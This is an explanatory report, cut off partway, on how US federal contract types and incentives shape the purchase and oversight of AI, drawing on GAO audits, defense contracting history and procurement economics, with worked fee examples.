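# How Government Contracting Incentives Shape the Adoption and Oversight of AI

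## How does the US government buy AI, and how does it pay for it?

Government contracting incentives are the rewards and penalties that a contract's terms create for the supplier and the agency. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because agencies get most of their AI from companies. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a Stanford University count cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. AI is a small part of federal contracting. US federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026).

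The main rulebook for this spending is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has been rewriting since April 2025. The council that oversees it posted new text for every part, and nearly all agencies adopted that text through class deviations, which authorize departures from the codified rules for a whole group of contracts. The Defense Department (also styled the Department of War since September 2025) adopted the new Part 16, which covers contract types, on March 16, 2026, through its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16*. The law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that the council proposed a permanent Part 16 through formal rulemaking on September 18, 2026, without a date for the final version.

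### One purchase from start to finish

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid for a tool called the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, which searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking so that staff could alert crisis responders. It is one of 13 AI purchases that GAO examined, and it is a useful example because it has ended. The VA retired the tool in January 2023, before it went into production. The rules described below are current, and most are newer than SoKat.

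A purchase begins with the program office, the staff who have the problem and will run whatever they buy. They write a requirement, a statement of what the agency needs. Before any award, officials also study the market, plan the acquisition and issue a solicitation inviting companies to make offers. In the SoKat case, VA officials looked at ready-made options, including existing contracts at the General Services Administration (GSA), then awarded a new contract to a single vendor to develop the tool.

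GSA runs shared purchasing for the whole government. It negotiates prices and terms with many companies in advance, and agencies then place orders at those prices. Its role is growing. An executive order of March 2025 directed agencies to buy common goods and services through GSA, and that August GSA reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ordering this way is quick, but the agency gives up some control over terms. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet a deadline for a tool that helped draft disaster plans. They told GAO that they could not then require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

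Federal agencies choose their own AI suppliers under instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets government-wide policy for the White House. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB's main memorandum on AI purchases, directs agencies to assemble a team with acquisition, technical, security, privacy and legal expertise. It also directs them to include contract terms on data, intellectual property and vendor lock-in (dependence on one supplier because leaving would cost too much).

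The contracting officer is the official who can legally award, sign, change or end a government contract. Program staff and technical specialists help judge the offers. The contracting officer negotiates the price and type of contract, and must usually record why that type suits the job. Under an executive order of April 2026, the head of the agency must also approve most large contracts that are not fixed-price.

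The agency then has to monitor the work. On contracts where the government carries cost risk, a contracting officer's representative tracks the contractor's performance and spending. For AI, OMB also requires an appropriate official to authorize the system before the agency uses it, and wants agencies to keep evaluating it afterwards. The VA ended the SoKat project because officials decided that the tool did not improve on what they already had by enough to justify the extra cost. At closeout, an agency that has decided against extending a contract works with the vendor to carry out the terms on data and rights. The agency should also record what went wrong. VA officials did not do this for SoKat, although the department had other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide, and GAO found that none of the four agencies in its sample collected such lessons systematically.

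### Contract types and who bears the risk

Contract types differ mainly in what happens when the work costs more or less than expected. Under a **firm-fixed-price contract**, the price stays the same whatever the contractor spends. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) gives the example of new cybersecurity software priced at $100 million. If the contractor spends $90 million, it earns $10 million, and if it spends more than $100 million, it bears the loss.

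The **cost-plus-fixed-fee contract**, a form of cost-reimbursement contract, is at the other end of the range. The government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee agreed at the start. If the estimated cost is $10 million and the fee is $2 million, the contractor earns $2 million whether the job comes in under or over the estimate. Federal law forbids a similar contract in which the fee is a percentage of the cost, because every extra dollar of spending would raise the contractor's profit.

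The **cost-plus-incentive-fee contract** lies between these two. The parties agree a target cost *T*, a target fee *F* and a share ratio, which is the split between government and contractor of any saving or overrun against the target. If the contractor's share is *s* and the actual cost is *C*, the government pays

price = C + F + s × (T − C)

The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a space launch system with a target cost of $200 million, a target fee of $16 million and an even split of any overrun or saving. If the work costs $190 million, the fee rises to $21 million and the government pays $211 million, which is $5 million less than the $216 million it expected to pay. If the work costs $210 million, the fee falls to $11 million and the government pays $221 million. Setting *s* to zero turns the formula into a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, and setting it to one turns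 it into a fixed price of *T* + *F*. The formula applies only between the minimum and maximum fees set in the contract. Once the fee falls to the minimum, the government pays for any further overrun, and once it rises to the maximum, the government keeps any further saving.

**Award-fee contracts** base part of the contractor's fee on officials' judgment instead of a formula. The usual kind repays costs and adds a small base fee, plus a share of an award pool that depends on how well officials think the contractor did on cost, schedule and technical performance. A contractor with a base fee of $1 million that earns 80 percent of a $10 million pool receives $9 million in fees. The government alone decides the award, and a contractor whose overall performance is below satisfactory gets nothing from the pool.

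In a **time-and-materials contract**, the government pays a set hourly rate for each category of worker, with profit built into the rate, plus the cost of materials. A **labor-hour contract** is the same but without the materials. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a security upgrade takes 1,500 hours of an IT specialist at $150 and 800 hours of a senior engineer at $200, for a total of $385,000 in labor, plus $115,000 in materials. The contract also sets a ceiling price, $700,000 in this example, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk unless the contracting officer agrees to raise it. The contractor can still gain by making each hour cheaper, for instance by paying its staff less than the rate assumes, but it doesn't gain from using fewer hours, because the government keeps that saving. The council's *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 16 therefore says that this type of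 contract offers "no positive profit incentive" for cost control or labor efficiency, and that agencies must supervise the work to make up for it.

| Contract type | What the government pays | If the work takes more than expected | If it takes less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-fixed-price | The agreed price | Contractor bears the overrun | Contractor keeps the saving |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee | Allowable costs plus a fee that moves by formula | Both share it, until the fee hits its minimum | Both share it, until the fee hits its maximum |
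| Cost-plus-award-fee | Allowable costs, any base fee, and an award that officials decide | Government bears it; the award may shrink | Government keeps it; the award may grow |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | Allowable costs plus a set fee | Government bears it | Government keeps it |
| Time-and-materials | Hours at set rates, plus materials at cost | Government bears it up to the ceiling | Government keeps it; contractor bills less |
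| Labor-hour | Hours at set rates | Government bears it up to the ceiling | Government keeps it; contractor bills less |

The table slightly oversimplifies. A contractor on a cost-reimbursement contract does not have to finish the job once the money in the estimate runs out, so the government can either add more or accept unfinished work. A fixed price protects the government's budget better than its schedule, since a contractor that is losing money may deliver late or do poor work.

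### Three ways in which AI enters government

Agencies buy some AI as a finished product or subscription. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, placed a firm-fixed-price order for a license to facial matching software, which it uses to check travelers' identities at airports, among other things. Under the FAR, contracting officers must generally buy commercial products and services at a fixed price and may not use cost-reimbursement contracts for them. The unit of pricing can still vary. Army officials told GAO that they turned down proposals for targeting software priced at around $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year across the fleet. GSA chose to pay by usage for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal staff, because it expected most employees to use it lightly. Sometimes an agency gets AI it didn't ask for, as when GSA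 bought software to track building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot.

Other AI is built to order, as SoKat was and much of Maven is. Maven is a program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency whose models analyze imagery and pick out potential targets for people to assess. Agencies often cannot describe exactly what they want from such systems in advance, which is the situation cost-reimbursement contracts are meant for. The Defense Department also uses other transaction agreements, which generally fall outside the FAR. Maven's officials told GAO that the department first funded the program without well-defined requirements so it could move fast, and that this left them unable to hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

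The remaining route is the hardest to see. An agency hires a firm to write code, process claims or draft a study, and the firm's employees use AI to do it. The agency has bought labor or a document, and no line in the contract need mention AI. OMB left this out of its 2025 memorandum, which does not govern AI "used incidentally by a contractor" while performing a contract. GAO's audit did not cover it either, since GAO counted a purchase as AI only where the contract paid for AI products, services, licenses, development or testing. (Officials often talk of buying "AI as a service", but they mean that the vendor runs the system and the agency pays for access to it. That belongs with subscriptions.)

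### How much the government spends on AI

The most recent attempt to measure the market is *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Using a commercial database, it counts 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion.

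Umbrella contracts explain most of that gap. An agency that knows it will need something repeatedly, but not how much, can sign an indefinite-quantity contract with a guaranteed minimum and a maximum. It then commits money beyond the minimum only as it places orders, so a contract with a $10 million maximum may lead to only $500,000 of work. Denford and colleagues found that contracts priced order by order account for the largest share of the potential value, although firm-fixed-price contracts are becoming more common. The $91.8 billion is therefore mostly what agencies may spend, and they had committed less than 8 percent of it.

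The same caution applies to their figure of 98.9 percent for the Defense Department's share. This is a share of contract ceilings, and a handful of very large umbrella contracts can raise it. Defense still clearly dominates, with 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, about three quarters, and $90.7 billion of the potential value. Its share of all federal contract dollars in fiscal 2025 was 64.5 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton among the large vendors and reports that 87 percent of vendors hold only one or two contracts.

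Growth rates from this series are less reliable than the levels. Obligations rose from $675 million in the previous edition to $7.2 billion in the new one, but the previous edition covered about 20 months and the new one about 30. The search for "AI" may have matched company names as well as contract subjects. In Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the first report in the series, the only three vendors with more than five contracts were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. Only 504 of the 663 contracts in that first data set showed a dollar value.

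The method probably misses much more AI spending than it wrongly includes. It overlooks purchases described only as "machine learning" or "analytics". More importantly, it cannot detect AI used in ordinary service work. According to GAO's *Governmentwide Contracting* (2025), services made up about $496 billion of the $755 billion that agencies committed to contracts in fiscal 2024. Contractors can use AI in that work without the contract description mentioning it. The $7.2 billion is well under one percent of federal contract spending over the period it covers. Nobody knows what the share would be if it included contractors' own use of AI.

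### Two problems with buying AI

A company selling AI knows what data it trained a model on, where the model fails and how much work a task took, while the agency has to find these things out. Agencies often lack the staff to do so. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed reported trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers, and VA officials buying a system to help assess benefits claims struggled to set the criteria for choosing a vendor. FEMA staff learned only by working with a damage-assessment model that it had difficulty telling one type of dwelling from another. When a contractor uses AI to deliver a service, the agency may not know that a model is involved.

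The other problem is that sellers respond to what the buyer pays for. A firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when a task takes fewer hours, while a firm on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, including by skipping tests the contract does not require. Officials can try to pay for several things at once, and Part 16 warns that a contract with incentives for only one of cost, performance and delivery may jeopardize control over the others. But they can pay only for what they can measure, and with AI the quality of the result is often the hardest thing to measure.

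## What has defense contracting shown about cost-plus and fixed-price contracts?

The Defense Department has debated how to pay contractors since at least the 1960s, and it has tried most payment methods on projects large enough to draw the attention of auditors and economists. Its record is the best available evidence on how sellers respond to payment terms, but it is hard to interpret because officials choose a contract type to suit the job, and risky jobs tend to overrun under any contract.

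### The share ratio and its two extremes

The price formula for a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract contains a simpler rule for the contractor's fee:

fee = F + s × (T − C)

As before, *F* is the target fee, *T* the target cost, *C* the actual cost and *s* the contractor's share. Contracting staff usually write the share as a ratio with the government's part first, so 70/30 means the contractor's share is 30 percent. As the cost analysts Braxton, Hetrick and colleagues point out in *Contract Incentives Under Uncertainty*, this notation covers the whole range from cost-plus-fixed-fee (100/0) to firm-fixed-price (0/100).

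Suppose the target cost is $10 million and the target fee is $1 million. At 70/30, a $2 million overrun takes $600,000 off the fee, and a $2 million saving adds the same amount. The two extremes treat the same results very differently:

| Share ratio | Work costs $8 million | Work costs $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 (cost-plus-fixed-fee) | Fee $1 million; government pays $9 million | Fee $1 million; government pays $13 million |
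| 70/30 | Fee $1.6 million; government pays $9.6 million | Fee $0.4 million; government pays $12.4 million |
| 0/100 (firm-fixed-price) | Profit $3 million; government pays $11 million | Loss $1 million; government pays $11 million |

Even the 100/0 contract gives the company some reason to control costs if its shareholders watch profit as a share of sales. A $1 million fee falls from 9.1 percent of the bill to 7.7 percent if the bill rises from $11 million to $13 million. Braxton and colleagues think this incentive matters more than critics of cost-plus contracts acknowledge.

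Weapons programs also use **fixed-price-incentive contracts**, which apply the same formula up to a ceiling price. With a ceiling of $13 million in this example, the contractor pays all costs above about $12.86 million.

Contract modifications can get around the formula. When officials add work to a contract, they raise both the target cost and the target fee, which is fair if the work is new. But if they use the same kind of modification to cover an overrun, the contractor gets more revenue with no loss of margin. Braxton and colleagues describe this as cost growth moving off the share line.

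### Hidden effort and hidden information

The share ratio matters mainly because officials can't see everything a contractor does, such as whether it put its best engineers on the job or pressed its suppliers for lower prices. Economists call this problem hidden effort, or moral hazard. Increasing the contractor's share addresses the problem directly, since at 0/100 every dollar the contractor saves is a dollar of profit.

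But a larger share also exposes the company to bad luck, and companies charge for that. Besser (2025) explains in *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base* that firms bidding at a fixed price add a buffer for cost increases and keep it as extra profit if the increases never come. The government can bear bad luck more cheaply because it spreads its risks over thousands of contracts. The best share is therefore usually between the extremes, and it should be smaller when luck has more effect on costs.

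Hidden information, or adverse selection, is a different problem. The contractor knows more than officials about what the job should cost, and it gains by persuading them to accept a high estimate. If a company expects to spend $9 million and gets officials to accept a target of $10 million, the 70/30 contract pays it an extra $300,000 without any reduction in its costs. Under a fixed-price contract, it would keep the whole $1 million. Economists call such gains information rents. They make it hard to choose a share ratio, because letting the contractor keep more of any savings also gives it more reason to inflate the estimate.

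Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993) addresses both problems at once by letting the contractor choose from a menu of contracts. Suppose officials don't know whether a company can do a job for $8 million or for $11 million. A single fixed price must be at least $11 million to be sure of attracting the company, which would give a low-cost company at least $3 million in profit. Officials could instead offer a choice between a fixed price of $9 million and repayment of costs plus a fee of $500,000. A low-cost company earns more at the fixed price. A high-cost company would lose $2 million at that price, so it chooses the cost-plus contract. Officials learn from the choice whether the company's costs are low or high.

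They pay for the information by letting the low-cost company keep $1 million and by leaving the high-cost company with little reason to save. A lower fixed price would push the low-cost company toward the cost-plus offer, where it could make less effort to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole's full version has a continuous range of options, in which companies that expect low costs take a large share of savings and overruns and companies that expect high costs take a small one.

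The menu works only if the government does not later use what it learned against the contractor. If a contractor expects that revealing low costs now will lower its price on the next contract, it has a reason to hide them.

### Profit that follows last year's costs

Defense purchasing routinely breaks that condition. *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994), by the economist William Rogerson, describes the problem. Once a company has won the competition to develop a weapon, it is usually the only possible producer, and it negotiates a new price for each batch. Officials base that price on the company's recorded costs plus a profit allowance that grows with those costs. Cutting costs on one batch therefore lowers the company's price and profit on the next.

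Suppose a company spends $100 million a year building missiles, and officials allow a profit of 10 percent. The company then finds a way to save $10 million a year. Under a fixed price, it keeps the full $10 million in the first year. The next year, officials see costs of $90 million and agree to a price of $99 million, so the company earns $9 million instead of $10 million, and its profit stays $1 million lower each year after that. Over five years, the change saves $50 million, of which the company keeps $6 million. If the new method required a $7 million investment that the company could not charge to the contract, it would be better off keeping the old method.

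Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract renewed every year, the company would gain nothing in the first year and lose $1 million in each of the next four. The federal ban on percentage-of-cost fees does not stop the fee on the next contract from falling when costs fall, because officials often calculate the fixed fee as a percentage of the estimated cost. Braxton and colleagues (2017) gave the regulatory limits on such fees as 15 percent for research and development and 10 percent for production and services.

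Longer contracts would let companies keep savings for longer. They would also let prices drift further from costs, which is hard to defend when a company reports large profits at public expense.

### Why changeable work favors cost-plus

Laffont and Tirole's approach assumes that both sides know what the contractor will build, but much of the trouble in real projects comes from discovering halfway through that the plans are wrong. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) develops a theory of this problem, starting from private construction, and concludes that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

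Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, set out a simpler version. The buyer chooses how complete to make the design and whether to pay a fixed price or cost-plus. Let τ be the chance that the design covers whatever happens, *v* the value of the finished project in that case, *v′* its value after a change the design did not cover, *c* the cost of the work and *d* the cost of the design. Then

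expected gain = τ × v + (1 − τ) × v′ − c − d

A fixed price lowers *c*, because the contractor keeps what it saves. Cost-plus raises *v′*, because the buyer can order a change without a fight over who pays for it. For a given design, a fixed price is better when

c(cost-plus) − c(fixed) > (1 − τ) × [v′(cost-plus) − v′(fixed)]

Suppose a cost-plus contract adds $2 million to the cost of the work, and renegotiating a fixed price wastes $10 million that a cost-plus contract would not. The fixed price is then the better choice only if the chance of an unplanned change is below 20 percent. That chance is higher on complex projects, because each improvement in the design costs more and the buyer therefore leaves more out.

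Bajari and colleagues tested related predictions on private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Owners awarded 44 percent of nonresidential projects by negotiation and 18 percent by open competitive bidding. They were more likely to negotiate when projects were more complex, and negotiated contracts are usually cost-plus. Public agencies in the same area used competitive bidding for 97 percent of their building projects. Bajari and colleagues concluded that this was probably losing agencies money on complex projects.

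This evidence shows what owners chose, but not that their projects turned out better. It is still useful because private owners spend their own money and don't need to impress a legislature. The data also concern how contracts were awarded more directly than how builders were paid. Bajari and colleagues offer another reason for negotiating, unrelated to payment. Owners can ask a builder for advice on the design before they sign, while a sealed bid gives them little besides a price.

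### Three fixed-price development programs

The Defense Department has tried several times to control the cost of new weapons by agreeing to a fixed price before anyone had built them. In the mid-1960s, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, it adopted total package procurement, which put development, production and early support into a single competitive contract. Officials hoped to get a firm price for everything while companies were still competing for the work.

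Lockheed underbid Boeing and Douglas in 1965 for a fixed-price contract to build the C-5A, a giant cargo plane. In 1968 A. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst, told Congress that the program could overrun by about $2 billion. The contract had a repricing formula, under which high costs on the first batch of planes raised the price of the second, so Lockheed carried less risk than the term "fixed price" suggested. The Air Force cut its order from 115 planes to 81 and in 1971 moved the contract to cost reimbursement, with Lockheed's loss set at $200 million. The Air Force later paid to replace the wings, which had cracked.

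In 1988, the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price-incentive contract to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The plane grew too heavy and fell behind schedule, and the companies could not finish it within the ceiling. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, before the A-12 had flown. The government demanded about $1.35 billion back, and the case stayed in the courts until it was settled in 2014.

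Boeing based the KC-46 refueling tanker on its 767 airliner, which should have made it easier to develop. In 2011, the company accepted a fixed-price-incentive development contract with a ceiling of about $4.9 billion. *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (Miller and Clift, 2025) cites press reports that Boeing's losses on the program had reached $7 billion by 2024. The ceiling protected the government's money, but the Air Force accepted its first tankers in 2019, well over a year late and with known faults in the camera system that guides refueling.

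These programs went wrong in different ways. On the C-5A, the government gave up the fixed price to keep its supplier in business. On the A-12 it got no aircraft, and on the KC-46 the company took the loss. Because these programs are famous for failing, they cannot show how often fixed-price development succeeds. Cost-reimbursement programs have failed too. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of purchasing, named two "disastrous outliers" to reporters in 2016: the A-12 and the Army's Future Combat Systems, a canceled family of vehicles and robots that ran on cost-reimbursement terms.

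The KC-46 has had a lasting effect on who will bid. Boeing's chief financial officer said in 2023 that the company did not intend to sign any more fixed-price development contracts. Besser reports that L3Harris took a similar position on work with unsettled specifications. According to Miller and Clift, Northrop Grumman declined to bid on certain programs, and Lockheed Martin warned it would turn down work that put too much development risk on industry. Companies that want better terms have good reason to say such things in public. But only a handful of firms can build a major weapon, and if two of them decline to bid, there may be no competition left to keep the price down.

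### The Pentagon's own studies of contract type

Kendall tried to settle the argument with data. Between 2013 and 2016, his office published four annual studies of major programs that statistically compared their contracts to look for factors associated with cost and schedule growth. After the first study, he said fixed-price contracts were no "magic bullet" for controlling cost, according to Hanscom Air Force Base's *Pentagon releases first annual acquisition report*.

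The Defense Department's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2014* found that some cost-type contracts controlled costs very well and others did not. Performance depended on whether the contract had objective incentives, such as a fee formula. In the foreword, Kendall called the debate between cost-type and fixed-price contracting "misguided". Cost-plus-incentive-fee and fixed-price-incentive contracts controlled cost, price and schedule as well as the other types or better, usually with lower profit margins. Firm-fixed-price contracts also held down contractors' costs, but the companies kept the savings, and some earned what Kendall called "spectacularly" high margins.

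Kendall also warned that a fixed price holds only if the work doesn't change. His example was the Expeditionary Combat Support System, a logistics software project that the Air Force canceled in 2012 after spending about $1 billion. He wrote that officials had modified its fixed-price contracts so often that they became almost indistinguishable from cost-plus ones.

The department acted on these results. By 2015 its policy was to use more formula incentives of both kinds, according to its *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2015* (2015). *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2016) covered 1,123 major contracts and 239 programs. Kendall's foreword put the five-year average of cost growth on the largest and riskiest programs at a 30-year low. The analysts again found that incentive contracts could give good cost control "at lower risk and lower price", in a passage quoted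 by the American Society of Military Comptrollers.

These studies can't easily separate the effect of contract type from the effect of risk. Officials give cost-plus contracts to risky programs, so if those contracts overrun more, the risk could explain the whole difference. Formula incentives may look more effective than they are for a similar reason. Officials can set a sensible target cost only when they already know roughly what the work costs, and programs with well-known costs are less likely to overrun anyway. A regression can adjust for the type of weapon or the stage of the program, but it can't easily adjust for what the contracting officer knew at signing. A convincing test would need similar programs that got different contract types for reasons unrelated to risk, and the Defense Department has never arranged one.

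The evidence also has measurement problems. Braxton and colleagues note that studies of historical cost growth mostly measure growth in what the government pays. That measure would leave out most of Boeing's $7 billion in losses. Large contracts also rarely have a single type, because officials set the type separately for each line item. Braxton and colleagues used a database of 56,547 line items worth about $396 billion, but had to find the share ratios in the original documents.

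There are also reasons to be cautious about the 30-year low. Kendall was reporting on the results of his own reforms, which included the push for incentive contracts, and newer contracts have had less time to overrun. *Annual Growth of Contract Costs for Major Programs* (Davis and Antón 2016), by two of the department's analysts, measures growth year by year, which makes old and new contracts easier to compare. The improvement may well be real, but it came during several reforms and tight budgets, so nobody can credit it to contract type alone.

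### Award fees that arrived regardless of results

For *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), GAO checked what the Defense Department had paid for with its award and incentive fees. Auditors drew a random sample of 93 from the 597 defense contracts that had such fees, were active from 1999 to 2003 and had at least one action worth $10 million or more. They read the contract files, questioned the officials in charge and compared the fees with the programs' results.

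The median contractor on an award-fee contract received 90 percent of the available fee, and GAO estimated that contractors received $8 billion in award fees across all such contracts. Officials paid 70 percent or less of the available fee in only 9 percent of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1 percent. On about half the contracts, they moved unearned fees into a later period, a practice called rollover, which gave contractors a second chance to earn an estimated $669 million.

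Four development programs accounted for about half of the award-fee money in the sample:

| Program | Growth in development cost | Award fee paid, as a share of what was available |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | 99.5% | 74% |

The Joint Strike Fighter figure is 100 percent because officials kept all the unearned money available for later periods. The main contractors on the four programs received a total of $1.7 billion in award fees.

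GAO traced this partly to what officials chose to reward. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half the award money, $28 million, depended on management criteria such as how quickly the company responded to officials and whether its paperwork arrived on time. A company could do well on these criteria while the ship ran late. Officials who work with a contractor every day may also find it hard to give the company a low rating. Earlier researchers had found that many evaluators started from the full fee and looked for reasons to deduct, when they should have started from zero.

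The contractor on the Airborne Laser, a missile-defense program, had received 95 percent of its available award fee despite delays and rising costs. In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency rewrote the fee plan so that payment depended on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The demonstration did not happen in time, and the contractor received none of the $73.6 million available.

Formula-based fees matched results more closely, because a missed target reduced the fee automatically, but they did not reliably produce good results. Of the 27 contracts with only incentive fees, 52 percent had overrun the target price or were likely to. The Navy expected one ship, the LPD 17, to exceed its $644 million target by at least 139 percent. An incentive fee produced large savings in only one case, $42 million on a batch of Patriot missiles, and officials there had a cost model from the previous production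 contract. GAO also cited studies since the 1960s that found incentive fees did little to control costs, partly because companies cared more about winning future contracts.

GAO's sample was random, so its payment figures are reliable for the contracts it covered. The figures don't show what award fees achieved, because GAO had no comparison group of similar programs without such fees. The rules reserve award fees for work that officials cannot judge by formula. Such work tends to be difficult, and those programs might have gone worse with a fixed fee. Officials believed the incentives had improved performance on 77 percent of the contracts, but the department could not show whether they were right, since it did not even track how much it paid in these fees.

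The findings did have consequences. Congress cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million in one year because of rolled-over fees, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. A 2009 change to the FAR prohibited rollover.

### A proposal to make honest estimates pay

Two theses finished in December 2025 at the Naval Postgraduate School, where the military trains many of its acquisition staff, try to fix the weakness in incentive fees that the menu of contracts was meant to solve. Besser, an Air Force contracting officer, wrote one, and Miller and Clift, a Marine and a Navy officer, wrote the other. Both theses recommend a scheme that Joseph San Miguel and Chong Wang, who supervised both, proposed in 2013.

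Miller and Clift first show that a simpler contract would reward honest estimates but give the contractor no reason to look for savings. The government would repay costs and add a bonus, minus a penalty for any gap between the contractor's estimate and its actual cost. A contractor that estimated $100 million and then found a way to finish for $90 million would therefore face the same penalty as one that overran by $10 million.

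In Wang and San Miguel's scheme, the contractor names its own target cost *T*, and the fee depends on that choice:

fee = N/T + (N/T²) × (T − C)

The government sets the constant *N* in advance. A higher target brings a lower target fee and a smaller share of any saving, so a company earns less if it pads its estimate. Rearranging the formula gives a total fee of N × (2T − C)/T², which is largest when *T* equals *C*. Suppose *N* is 1,000, with costs in millions, and the company expects to spend $100 million. It earns $10 million if it names that figure as its target, $9.83 million if it names $115 million, and $9.69 million if it names $85 million.

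In this example, the company has only a weak incentive to estimate honestly. Padding the estimate by 15 percent costs it $170,000, or 1.7 percent of its fee, and a company that expects officials to base future prices on this contract might accept that loss. The incentive to save is also modest, because with an honest target the company keeps 10 cents of each dollar it saves, compared with 30 cents under a 70/30 contract.

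Miller and Clift's instructions for using the scheme also weaken it. The formula produces honest estimates only if *N* doesn't depend on what the contractor says. But Miller and Clift calculate *N* from the target cost and advise officials to review it after seeing the contractor's estimate. If the company in the example expects officials to recalculate *N* from its own figure, naming $115 million earns it $11.3 million, and padding the estimate becomes profitable again. Officials would have to commit to *N* before seeing any estimate, so they would still have to rely on their own knowledge of the cost.

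Besser acknowledges that the formula also penalizes an honest mistake as heavily as a lie, and that smaller companies, which have fewer staff to prepare estimates, would bear more of that risk. He thinks it suits the design and testing of prototypes but would be pointless for costs that a contractor cannot influence, such as airfares. Miller and Clift tested their spreadsheet on simulated program data. Neither thesis reports a trial of the scheme on a real contract or settles how companies would respond to it.

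### How much of this applies to AI?

The defense record applies most directly to AI built to order for an agency. Officials in the Maven program began without well-defined requirements, as buyers of new aircraft often do, and Bajari and Tadelis's reasoning suggests that a fixed price would have been a poor choice at that stage. The closest precedent is probably the Air Force's canceled logistics software, where constant changes turned a fixed-price contract into something like a cost-plus one. The executive order of April 2026 requires agency heads to approve most large contracts that are not fixed-price. This pushes officials toward fixed prices, and they may fix the price of work they cannot yet describe.

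Rogerson's argument also applies well beyond weapons. Any contractor whose next price depends on the hours or costs it recorded last time can earn less by becoming more efficient, and AI that does the work of staff is an extreme case.

GAO's findings on award fees are a warning to agencies that want to judge AI systems by opinion because they lack a good measure of quality. Contractors can collect nearly the whole fee for being cooperative. The Airborne Laser program suggests paying for a specific demonstration instead, although an AI system can pass a demonstration and still fail in ordinary use. A contractor with a strong incentive to cut costs may also cut testing, and a fee formula based on cost does nothing to prevent that.

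The share ratio is less useful for AI than for missiles. Officials saved money on the Patriot because they had a cost model from an earlier batch. A new AI system has no earlier batch, and the costs of computing and data change so quickly that old figures are misleading. A subscription to a commercial chatbot has no target cost. The vendor sets a price for many customers, and the agency never sees what the service costs to run. In such a purchase, the information hidden from the agency is mostly about how well the product works, and neither Laffont and Tirole's menu nor the new fee formula would reveal that.

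AI companies also depend less on the government than weapons makers do. A missile manufacturer that dislikes a contract has few other buyers, while most large AI developers can sell elsewhere. The manufacturer may also make up for a low development bid during production, because it will be the only company able to build the missile. A software company has no production run, since another copy costs almost nothing to make, so it has to recover the loss through renewals, extra users and later changes to the system.

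## Does paying contractors by the hour discourage them from using AI?

A firm that bills by the hour has a financial reason to keep AI out of its billable work, because it loses revenue when a job takes less time and may also have to pay for the AI. The same time savings affect a firm's finances very differently under other types of contract.

### One job under four contracts

Suppose an agency hires a firm to review an archive of old case files, a job that takes 20,000 hours. The firm charges $150 an hour and spends $135, so the agency pays $3 million and the firm makes a profit of $300,000. With a $100,000 AI tool, the firm could finish in 14,000 hours. Its costs, including the tool, would fall from $2.7 million to $1.99 million, a saving of $710,000. The type of contract determines who gets the saving.

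| Contract | Firm's profit with AI (was $300,000) | Agency pays (was $3 million) | Agency saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-hour, firm cannot bill for the tool | $110,000 | $2.1 million | $900,000 |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee, $300,000 fee | $300,000 | $2.29 million | $710,000 |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee, 20 percent contractor share | $442,000 | $2.432 million | $568,000 |
| Firm-fixed-price, $3 million | $1.01 million | $3 million | Nothing |

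Under the labor-hour contract, the agency saves $900,000, which is more than the tool saves overall, because part of the agency's saving comes out of the firm's profit. The firm loses its $15 margin on 6,000 hours, or $90,000, so it would be worse off even if the tool were free. The tool costs it another $100,000, so the agency gets its saving only if the firm is willing to give up $190,000.

Under the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the firm neither gains nor loses when its costs fall, because its fee stays the same. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2026) states that this type of contract gives a contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs".

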